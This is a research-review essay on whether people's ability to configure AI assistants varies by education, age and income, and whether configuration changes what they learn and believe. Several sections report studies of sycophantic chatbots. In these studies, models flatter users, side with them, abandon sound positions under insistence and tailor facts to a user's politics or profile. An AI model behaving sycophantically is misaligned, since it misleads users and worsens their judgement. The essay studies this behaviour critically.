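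Lack of interest seems to keep more people away from chatbots than lack of skill does. Six in ten of the Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason. Fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how, so a course in using AI would address a problem that most of them don't think they have. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year.

### Whether the gaps are closing

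The age gap in ChatGPT use has developed as one would expect of a technology that young people adopted first. The shares below come from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026).

| Year | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 4% | 8.3 | 29 |
| 2024 | 43% | 6% | 7.2 | 37 |
| 2025 | 58% | 10% | 5.8 | 48 |
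| 2026 | 61% | 19% | 3.2 | 42 |

The ratio fell every year, while the gap in percentage points grew until 2025 and then shrank. People in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with the youngest group, at 55%. Pew reworded its question in 2026, which may explain part of that year's change, but the older groups' gains are large.

Evidence on the other gaps is less encouraging. Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a representative panel of 12,224 US residents in two waves spanning a year. Younger people and those with a college education, higher incomes, above-average internet literacy or analytical jobs were more likely to use language models. These gaps did not appear to be shrinking, and many seemed to be widening. One year of widening this early in adoption is consistent with both normalization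 and stratification.

### A smaller education gap than the internet had

A fairer test compares AI with the internet when the same share of people used each. Comparing them by years since launch mixes how fast a technology spreads with how unequally it spreads. Watanabe therefore matched each country's rate of AI use in 2025 to the year when its rate of internet use was closest, accepting only matches within five percentage points. In Greece, for example, 44.1% of people used AI in 2025 and 44.4% used the internet in 2010. Sixteen of 35 European countries had a match, and the matching years ranged from 2003 to 2010.

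The median gap in use between the most and least educated groups was 28.6 percentage points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. The most educated were typically 2.8 times as likely as the least educated to use AI, and had been 3.9 times as likely to use the internet. The percentage-point gap was smaller for AI in 15 of the 16 countries, and the ratio was smaller in 13. The table shows how much the pattern varies across six of the countries. Each cell gives the least educated group's rate, then the most educated group's, with the ratio in brackets.

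| Country | AI, 2025 | Internet, matched year |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 28.0%, 54.1% (1.9) | 2003: 22.3%, 78.9% (3.5) |
| Greece | 18.9%, 66.4% (3.5) | 2010: 16.1%, 75.9% (4.7) |
| Latvia | 42.4%, 46.9% (1.1) | 2004: 19.2%, 63.8% (3.3) |
| Malta | 14.9%, 71.5% (4.8) | 2007: 28.4%, 91.6% (3.2) |
| Romania | 10.0%, 41.0% (4.1) | 2006: 1.7%, 65.8% (38.7) |
| Spain | 20.2%, 50.6% (2.5) | 2003: 14.9%, 71.2% (4.8) |

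The result for ratios is fragile, partly because ratios are unstable when rates are very low. If 2.7% of the least educated Romanians had been online in 2006 instead of 1.7%, the ratio would have been 24 instead of 39. The number of countries is also small. If AI and the internet were equally unequal and each country were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 3 would occur about 2% of the time. Five of the 16 countries were matched to the first year of internet data, and an earlier year might have matched better. Without them the split is 9 to 2, and one at least that lopsided would occur by chance 6.5% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The share of countries with a smaller ratio for AI hardly changes (from 81% to 82%), so the test fails mainly because fewer countries remain. The result weakened more when Watanabe required matches within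 2.5 points, which left only 7 of 10 countries with a smaller ratio for AI.

The result in percentage points keeps its direction in all of these checks. It also holds in every matched country when the comparison is limited to people aged 25 to 54, which removes most students, or to people aged 55 to 74. But its size depends on how many people had degrees. Suppose that 15% of a country's people are graduates, and that 80% of graduates and 33% of everyone else are online. Overall use is then 40%. If 35% are graduates and everyone else's rate is still 33%, only about 53% of graduates need to be online to produce the same total. Europe has many more graduates than it had in 2005, which accounts for part of the smaller AI gap. In two checks that allowed for this, with seven and eight countries, the AI gap was only 10 to 11 points smaller, instead of 28.

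However, newer technologies do not always have smaller education gaps. Watanabe made the same comparison for internet banking and found a larger ratio than the internet's in 12 of 15 countries.

The finding also calls for caution because it covers places where the internet arrived late. Most of the unmatched countries, including Germany, France and Sweden, dropped out because internet use there was already more common when the data began than AI use was in 2025. Watanabe had also seen some of the figures beforehand and expected a smaller gap, and readers cannot verify that the analysis plan came before the results. Most likely, AI use in these countries is less divided by education than internet use was, by an amount between modest and large. That favours normalization for access, but research on the internet showed that access can equalise while differences in how people use it persist.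 A survey question about the last three months does not distinguish a person who has never changed a setting from one who has a page of standing instructions.

### Confidence and awareness

Confidence in using chatbots is a closer indicator of who configures them than use alone. About three in ten Americans under 30 told Pew that they were extremely or very confident using chatbots, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. Much of this fivefold gap reflects the gap in use, because the figures are shares of all adults in each age group, including those who do not use chatbots. Dividing by the share who do use them gives about 45% of younger users and 26% of older ones, a less than twofold difference.

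Self-ratings may mislead in research on AI, as they did in research on the web. Equal shares of men and women now use ChatGPT, but 22% of men described themselves as highly confident with chatbots, compared with 15% of women.

In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues ran a field study in April and May 2025 with 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Google Gemini users in the United States. They asked participants to open their own settings and look at ChatGPT's memory log, a list of facts the system had stored about them. Of the ChatGPT users, 60% had entries in the log, but 68% had not known it existed, including 55% of those with entries. Gemini drew on users' search history instead at the time, and 67% of its users had not known this.

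People cannot correct or switch off a feature they have never heard of, so most of these participants could not yet configure memory. Such widespread lack of awareness also has limited power to explain differences between groups of users, because if two thirds of users do not know about a feature, many educated users almost certainly don't either. Wang and colleagues recorded participants' ages but not their education or income, and did not report awareness by age group.

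The same study suggests that preferences change once people see what a setting does. After reading their logs, 91% of ChatGPT users said they would use memory in future. They then put 13 questions to their own accounts, on subjects such as films, haircuts and credit cards, and copied the answers to the researchers. At the end, only 26% chose to keep personalization on. For Gemini, the share fell from 92% to 27%. Part of the fall may come from the wording, because the researchers first asked whether people would use the feature and later offered them instructions for turning it off. Even so, settings that people have not changed are weak evidence of what they want.

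Wang and colleagues asked another 1,200 people to write an instruction telling a chatbot when to personalize its answers. Some instructions set clear limits, such as never for work or only for food. Many were too vague to act on, like "Dear Chatbot kindly help me personalize my choices". The people who wrote these could write a sentence, and the survey had told them that the option existed, but they lacked a definite idea of what they wanted. A request for criticism may be easier to formulate than one about personalization, but the result is evidence against the view that anyone who can type can configure a chatbot.

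Users can't reliably check a setting by asking the assistant about it. Among participants who had given ChatGPT their name in its custom instructions, 39% were told that it did not know their name.

### How many people configure anything

Anthropic (2026) has published one of the few measurements of configuration in real conversations. Its AI Fluency Index used a language model to check 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours. In 30% of conversations, users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them, while in 85.7% they refined or built on earlier answers. Anthropic recommends giving such instructions more often, and one of its suggested sentences is the one the café owner used, "Push back if my assumptions are wrong".

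The 30% is a share of conversations, so it does not show how many people configure AI. Three in ten users might set terms every time, or every user might do so in three conversations out of ten. Configuration would divide users sharply in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Anthropic gives no breakdown by education, age or income. It excluded trivial exchanges and warns that its users are probably early adopters already comfortable with AI, so the rate in the general population may well be lower. However, a count of requests made in conversations could miss people with good standing instructions, who have less need to repeat them.

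The 30% figure also combines requests that might improve a user's thinking with requests about manner. A related result suggests that giving detailed directions and examining the answer are different habits. In conversations that produced a document, a program or something similar, users were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format and 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal, but 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. Some may have tested what they made elsewhere, where Anthropic could not see it.

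The closest thing to a base rate for lasting configuration comes from recruitment for a study of why people customize AI. To find people to interview by questionnaire, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, asked 1,071 British and American users whether they had personalized an AI companion "in a more permanent way", for example through custom instructions or by creating their own version of an assistant. Of these, 213 (20%) said yes, but 16 of them had misunderstood the question. The true rate could be higher, because someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets may not think of it as a companion. It could also be lower, because the participants came from Prolific, a paid survey website whose users are probably more at ease with technology than average.

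The final 169 participants in Skjuve and colleagues' study wanted many things from customization, including practical help, emotional support, reliability, playfulness and pushback. Most were between 25 and 54, but this does not show that people of that age customize more, because the researchers do not give the ages of the people they turned away. They also did not ask participants about education.

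OpenAI has disclosed a usage figure for a single preset, a personality called Nerdy that it retired in March 2026. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. The company was investigating why its models had begun to mention goblins oddly often, and traced the bug to Nerdy's training. Nerdy was one of the few presets with some bearing on how people think, since its hidden instructions called for enthusiasm about "the scientific method, and critical thinking".

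The 2.5% figure is the share of ChatGPT responses that used the Nerdy preset, not the share of people who customize ChatGPT. A few heavy users could account for much of it, and it omits every other preset, all custom instructions and anything users asked for in conversation. ChatGPT now offers six alternatives to its default. If each had been as popular as Nerdy, they and Nerdy together would have shaped 17.5% of responses. If Nerdy was unusually popular, the total would be much smaller.

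### How far the evidence supports the premise

Searches have found no study that breaks configuration down by education, age or income. Researchers have measured general AI literacy, as Savoldi, Bentivogli and colleagues (2025) did among 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, but that is not the same as configuration. AI companies could fill part of the gap, since they know which accounts have custom instructions and could survey a sample of the owners. For now, the first premise is inferred from unequal use, unequal confidence and earlier findings on digital skills.

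There is strong reason to infer that, across the whole population, more educated people are more likely to configure AI. Europeans with a tertiary education are 2.2 times as likely to use AI as those with the least schooling. For the two groups to configure AI at equal rates, the least educated users would have to be 2.2 times as likely as tertiary-educated users to configure their assistants, and nothing suggests that they are. But most of this inequality is a first-level divide in access and use, and it would shrink as more people started using AI, even if nobody learned anything about configuration.

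The inference is much weaker among people who already use AI, though some evidence supports it. People with more education did better in most performance tests of digital skills, and configuring an assistant looks like a similar skill. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) asked 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder. Those on the upper and middle steps used chatbots more for work and learning, where it would be worth asking for a critical answer, and those on the lowest three steps used them more for entertainment.

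Less educated people who already use AI are unlikely to be typical of their group. They took up a new technology before most people like them, which suggests curiosity or a practical need, and either might lead them to experiment with settings. A survey of current users could therefore find a small gap between education levels that grows as less interested people start using AI. It still seems more likely than not that graduates who use AI configure it more often than other users do, and that younger users do so more often than older ones. The size of these differences is unknown, and the evidence fits a difference of a few percentage points as well as it fits a large one.

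AI could also plausibly reverse the old pattern. People who had learned how computers work got more out of menus, file systems and search operators. But a retired nurse can tell an AI assistant to "explain that again without the jargon" as easily as a programmer can. Older people might gain most, since the Dutch tests suggested that difficulty operating the technology was what held them back.

The 6,482 real prompts that Bassignana and colleagues collected slightly support this view. People at the top of the ladder wrote the shortest prompts, averaging 18.4 words, compared with 27.0 for people at the bottom. Upper-class prompts were also a little more abstract. Bassignana and colleagues suggest that a wider vocabulary lets people say the same thing in fewer words. But a longer, more concrete request may tell an assistant more about what the person needs. People lower on the ladder also greeted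 and thanked the chatbot slightly more often, though this difference was not statistically significant. Someone who treats an assistant as a conversation partner might find it natural to tell it to slow down or be frank. None of these measurements counts instructions about the assistant's behaviour, so this view remains a conjecture.

Ease of expression cannot fully explain who configures AI, though. Anthropic's users could all have set terms by writing a plain sentence, and in 70% of conversations they did not. It seems that asking often does not occur to users, and being able to ask in ordinary language does not change that. If so, education should matter less for requests made in conversation than for standing instructions, which users must first find in a menu, and most for requests that depend on noticing a flaw.

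Researchers could test this much as Hargittai tested web users. They could give participants a plan with a doubtful assumption, such as the café's 200 customers a day, let them work on it with an assistant, and count how many ask for criticism. If 30% of graduates and 20% of other users did so, a study with about 300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

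## Whether configuration changes what people learn and believe

The argument's second premise is that configuring an assistant changes what people know and how well they reason. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave people differently configured assistants and then tested them. In most of them, the researchers wrote the instructions and participants could not change them. This makes cause and effect clear, because people who would ask for a better assistant were no more likely to get one. But it leaves open whether users would write such instructions themselves, keep to them, or want them.

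### A tutor that gives hints instead of answers

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report on a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. In each of the four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on a set of problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one from the practice set.

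The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice. Some classes had just their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had a longer hidden prompt containing correct solutions to each problem, the mistakes that teachers expected, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

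The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated by adding the estimated effect of each program to the average of the classes without AI.

| Condition | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores, with a plausible range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2. The better configuration therefore prevented harm but did not teach students more than a textbook did. The two programs' exam scores differed by 5 points, or about 0.18 standard deviations, which is enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 57th percentile.

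GPT Base could have done harm by making mistakes or by making it too easy to copy answers. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But its logical errors, by far the most common kind, did no detectable extra harm to students' results on the matching exam problems. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used it as a crutch. Models have since become reliable at school mathematics, which makes copying more tempting.

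The prompt for GPT Base already told the model to act as a tutor and help the student solve the problem. Many users would probably write a similarly general request, but it did not protect students' learning. GPT Tutor had a stricter rule and material from teachers, including solutions, and the trial cannot show which mattered more. A user today may not need the teachers' solutions, since a current model can work them out. But students in the trial could not switch the rule off, whereas someone who has told their own assistant to give only hints can cancel that instruction when a deadline is near.

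Students also misjudged the effect. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had. A user who tries both and keeps the one that feels more instructive could easily choose the wrong one.

Prompted tutors can improve learning as well as prevent harm. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Students learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. The researchers gave each model only two prompts, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for tutoring, and left the choice of what to teach to the model. But the study did not include an ordinary chatbot for comparison, so part of the gain may come from having structured lessons at all.

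### Assistants that agree and assistants that object

Configuration can also change people's judgements on questions with no agreed right answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

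The table gives the average rating with the sycophantic version minus the average with the other version.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for a single exchange, but they were smallest in the most realistic experiment. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the objecting version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

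The two versions were opposites, which makes the effects look larger than those of a sensible request for criticism. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the chatbots in the live experiment were copies of GPT-4o with different instructions. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as the reverse. The researchers included no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of condemnation.

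The experiments also show better judgement only where there is a standard to judge it by. In the imagined disputes, forum readers had found the person at fault, so feeling less in the right brought participants closer to that verdict. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some of the people whom the chatbot made more willing to apologize may have done nothing wrong.

How right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whom the chatbot sided with, not on whether its tone was warm and informal. This suggests that ChatGPT's controls for warmth and enthusiasm, though popular, are the wrong ones for improving judgement. Changing whom the chatbot sides with takes an instruction about the substance of its answers.

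*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, extends this to politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average person's. Becoming less certain improves calibration only for people who were too certain before, which is hard to establish for political attitudes. Inflated self-ratings are easier to recognise as a mistake, since people cannot all be better than average.

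Participants in both sets of experiments preferred the version that was worse for them. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted them more and were about 13% more willing to ask the sycophantic AI again. They often described it as objective or fair. Rathje and colleagues' participants chose to talk to the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but the challenging ones highly biased.

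Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain by presenting one-sided facts, whereas people enjoyed the chatbots because they felt validated. An assistant could in principle validate users and still present the facts on both sides. A user who wants validation and balanced facts would have to ask for both, since "be nice to me" and "be honest with me" each cover only one.

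It is unclear how long these effects last. Cheng and colleagues questioned people right after the conversation, and the Turkish students took each exam in the same session as the practice. If someone used the same settings every day for a year, the effects might build up, or the person might get used to them.

### Whether an instruction makes a model less agreeable

Asking for honesty benefits users only if the model complies. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested this with eight models that were current in September 2026. Another language model played a user who kept pressing for a particular answer over five messages, for example by asking for a complaint that accused a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. A separate model checked the replies for unjustified agreement, praise or blame. Its scores agreed with human judges' scores about as closely as the judges'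 scores agreed with each other.

Without a special instruction, the models gave in at some point in 26% to 64% of 390 such conversations. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced this rate for every model. The rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of the remaining failures were minor. In 33% of conversations without the instruction and 5% with it, a model abandoned a sound position it had stated merely because the user insisted.

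The same instruction made the models colder. In 110 other conversations, the judge checked whether the assistant acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances. Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote an instruction that asked for both firmness and warmth. On the four models they tried, it cut sycophancy by about half or more without making the replies colder. They had adjusted the wording to suit their own scoring rules, so a typical user would probably get weaker results.

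Shorter instructions and older models have produced worse results. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged a dispute in which one party was the user. Telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, not to be sycophantic barely affected its strong bias towards the user, but the same instruction made GPT-4.1 biased against the user. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes both kinds of failure across six models. An explicit instruction against sycophancy made Llama agree more with the user and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree.

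An instruction can also replace errors with vagueness. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models on questions in which the user stated a false belief. Warning the models against sycophancy reduced the rate at which they switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when the models answered without reasoning first, the warning also worsened DeepSeek's and Doubao's calibration by turning about a fifth of their correct answers into uncertain ones.

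The wording of the instructions may explain these results, though nobody has tested this directly. "Don't be sycophantic" may only push a model to disagree more, so that it objects to sound plans as well as bad ones, while a detailed instruction specifies that the model should change its mind in response to evidence but not insistence. If so, wording a request well matters more than knowing that one can make it, and customization literacy takes more skill than typing a sentence seems to require. But the tests that went well also used newer models, which may follow any instruction better.

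Users might configure an assistant to similar effect without knowing it, just by sounding open to correction, for example by writing "I might be wrong about this". Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sent 14 models 3,298 messages containing doubtful claims. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages from users who seemed unreceptive to disagreement, but with 14.0% of those from users who seemed highly receptive. The messages differed in other ways too, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

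Checking whether an instruction works takes more than one question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a quick probe in which a user asks whether movies are getting longer and then, separately, whether they are getting shorter. A sycophantic chatbot is likely to affirm both. But 94% of the failures that Pulipaka and colleagues' judge cited came after the assistant's first reply, when the user had started to push. A person who compares only first answers with and without an instruction would miss most of the instruction's effect.

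Combining these tests with the experiments on people allows a rough guess at how much an instruction helps. The balanced instruction prevented sycophancy in about 19 of every 100 conversations with GPT-6 Astra and about 40 of every 100 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If avoiding sycophancy changes a person's sense of being in the right by one point out of seven, as in the live conversations about real conflicts, the average change per conversation is about 0.2 points for GPT-6 Astra and 0.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both figures are probably too high for everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed their conversations to provoke sycophancy and Cheng and colleagues compared two extremes. The difference between the models also shows that an instruction helps less when the model is already less sycophantic without it.

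### What memory and profiles do

Users may also change how agreeable an assistant is by telling it about themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before each message. When the profile matched the person in the message, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match and not just to the extra text. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

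*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 American college students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers asked five models for personal advice, with and without a summary of what each student's chats had revealed. The summary increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, which suggests that developers can build memory without this side effect.

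Jain and colleagues also tested whether two of the models explained politics from the user's point of view. The models did this more when they had correctly inferred the user's views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred politics reasonably accurately for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Participants had used the chatbot for whatever they liked, so many had probably revealed their politics without meaning to configure anything.

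In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers told ChatGPT the political leanings of supposed users, either by entering them in the custom instructions or by mentioning them so that the memory feature would store them. Most of the answers contained overlapping suggestions, but ChatGPT also tailored them to the supposed user's politics. When the researchers asked for the news from a particular month, the answers varied greatly between supposed users. They found no consistent difference between the two methods, so a passing remark may affect answers as much as a deliberate setting.

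People who configure more may not end up better informed. A user who fills in the custom instructions field with a profession, interests and opinions may get more relevant answers, but also more agreement than someone who leaves it empty. OpenAI's assistant can now compile much the same profile from past chats, so careful users need to know when to exclude personal information as well as when to supply it.

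### When users choose for themselves

There is far less evidence on configurations that people chose. The closest thing to a direct test is a trial by Franco and colleagues, described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. One group could only browse the web, a second could use ChatGPT freely, and a third could use ChatGPT and received brief written guidance on using it to learn. All the students then took a 15-question exam without help and earned money for correct answers.

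The group that used ChatGPT freely scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than the browsing group, and the group given guidance scored 0.12 lower, but neither difference was significant. If the three groups were about equal in size, guidance could still have a true benefit over free use of perhaps 0.04 standard deviations, but a benefit as large as the 0.18 that separated GPT Tutor from GPT Base is unlikely. Telling students how to use an assistant well therefore achieved less than building the rule into it. However, free use of ChatGPT did no harm in this trial, so the guidance had none to prevent, and 20 minutes gives people little time to change their habits.

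*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) followed 153 students in a university course on mathematical proofs. A randomly chosen half got access to an AI system first. While only they had it, they scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the other students, but their exam scores did not differ significantly. Once everybody had access, students could choose between a chatbot and a tool that gave feedback only after they submitted a proof attempt. Every 100 additional messages to the chatbot were associated with an exam score about 3 points lower. Use of the feedback tool was not associated with lower scores.

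The second result is a correlation, and it may arise because students who find a course hard have more reason to ask for help. The researchers found that students with less confidence in their ability used the chatbot more and then scored lower. A one-point drop in confidence corresponded to 0.62 fewer exam points through greater chatbot use, which is a small difference. If this is cause and effect, the students who most needed an assistant that made them try first were the least likely to work that way. That would support the argument that choice favours people who are already doing well, though these students were known to differ in confidence, not in social class.

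No published experiment appears to follow the whole process from the instruction a user writes to what that user later believes. Researchers could easily run one by asking people to set up an assistant for advice on a disputed question, giving half of them their own settings and half the default, and testing everyone's knowledge and confidence a month later.

### Ability is not aim

Educated people may be better at configuring AI but not use that skill to become better informed. Someone who can write precise instructions can use them to get comfort, or the best arguments for their own party, as easily as to get criticism.

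An experiment gives reason to worry about how configuration might change what people learn and believe. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 Americans the results of a fictional skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

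About 75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. At first glance the cream seems to work, because the largest number in the table is for patients who used it and improved. People who were good with numbers were more likely to see that patients who used the cream did worse. Other participants saw the same figures labeled as data on whether crime had fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The ban looked effective in some versions and harmful in others.

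Now people's politics affected their answers, and the most numerate participants were the most divided. They were about 45 percentage points more likely to interpret the data correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it did not. For the least numerate, the difference was about 25 points. Kahan and colleagues argue that people accept a first impression they like, and that those with the skill to check it do so only when they dislike it. Their skill therefore helps them mainly when the right answer suits their politics.

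An AI assistant could give anyone this habit and make it quicker to practice. A graduate might tell it to find every flaw in a study that annoys her but only ask for a summary of one that pleases her. Each request is reasonable on its own, and the first is the kind of critical instruction that is supposed to improve her thinking. Reasoning carefully about the answers might not protect her. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical model in which even a person who updates beliefs perfectly rationally can become more and more confident in a false idea, because the assistant affirms each bolder version of it.

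Whether better-educated users would end up worse informed depends on how often they configure their assistants, what they ask for and what each choice does. Suppose that on a 20-question test, people who ask their assistants for criticism get two more answers right than they would with the default settings, and people who ask for agreement get three fewer. Suppose also that 40% of graduates and 20% of other people configure their assistants. If 80% of those users in each group want criticism and the rest want agreement, graduates' average score rises by 0.4 and other people's by 0.2, so the gap widens. If only half want criticism, the averages fall by 0.2 and 0.1, and the gap narrows. The gap stays the same if 60% want criticism.

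Even then, graduates would know more overall unless their losses exceeded their initial lead. That is most likely on politically contested topics, where Lind and Boomgaarden found no link between education and knowledge. It also requires that the model change the facts it gives on request, not just its tone, and that the user not hear the other side from colleagues, newspapers or relatives.

The experiment by Kahan and colleagues is weaker support for this outcome than its fame suggests. Attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), who used a large representative sample of Americans, found no link between people's skill with numbers and how far politics biased their reasoning. It is safer to claim that this skill does not protect people from political bias than that it makes the bias worse. Skill with numbers is also not the same as education, and how people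 interpret a table about gun control is a poor guide to how they ask about mortgages or a child's fever.

How much people prefer agreeable answers also varies with the situation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings of AI answers. In each, the preferred answer was most often as agreeable as the alternative. The more agreeable answer had an advantage of 10.6 percentage points in one collection and 1.5 in another. When a user had made an unfounded moral claim, raters on an open website favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters recruited in five countries to represent diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Many of these raters were judging answers to somebody else's question, which may make honesty easier to like. Cheng and colleagues' participants, who were getting answers about their own quarrels, preferred the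 flattering AI.

Another reason to expect skill to favour accuracy on balance is that getting agreement from an assistant takes hardly any skill. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did by default in 2025, so users who wanted reassurance did not have to ask for it. Getting useful criticism takes more skill, as the instructions that backfired show. Skill therefore gives users a much larger advantage when they want the truth than when they want reassurance. This would change if companies made their defaults strict, because people would then need to know how to ask for flattery.

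Aims are also likely to differ more by subject than by person. The café owner wants her plan to work with real customers, and a wrong answer will cost her $67,200. She loses almost nothing by being wrong about gun control, and agreeing with her friends may matter more to her than the facts. Customization literacy should therefore bring the most reliable gains in practical matters such as money, health and study, where people bear the consequences of their own mistakes. In politics, it is more likely to divide educated users, making some better informed and others more firmly wrong, than to move them all in one direction.

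## Whether AI narrows or widens differences between users

The argument's third premise is that AI does not offset the configuration gap by helping weaker users more. The main reason to doubt it is skill levelling, an idea that comes from 2023 workplace studies in which the weakest business writers, consultants and customer support agents gained the most from AI. But people who do the same job usually have similar schooling, so these studies could not show whether AI helps less educated people catch up with graduates.

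### The same task for more and less educated people

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by giving 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve online between September and November 2025. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of a university or technical course. The more educated group had completed more than half of one, and most had graduated.

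Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliances store. They had to find the cause in a report containing text, a figure and a table, and reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. A short tutorial explained how to use the assistant. Good answers earned up to about $18 in supermarket gift cards. Another AI model graded the replies. Two economics students graded a tenth of them by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and gave very similar marks.

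The table gives most results in standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically lie from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. Zero is the average score for less educated participants without AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task score with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
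| Found the root cause without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the root cause with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |
| Later questions, after working without AI | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Later questions, after working with AI | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

Without AI, the average more educated participant did better than about 71% of the less educated ones, compared with about 56% when both groups had AI. The assistant closed three quarters of the gap, and less educated people who had it did far better than more educated people who did not. The remaining gap of 0.139 could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a gap of about 0.31, more than half the original.

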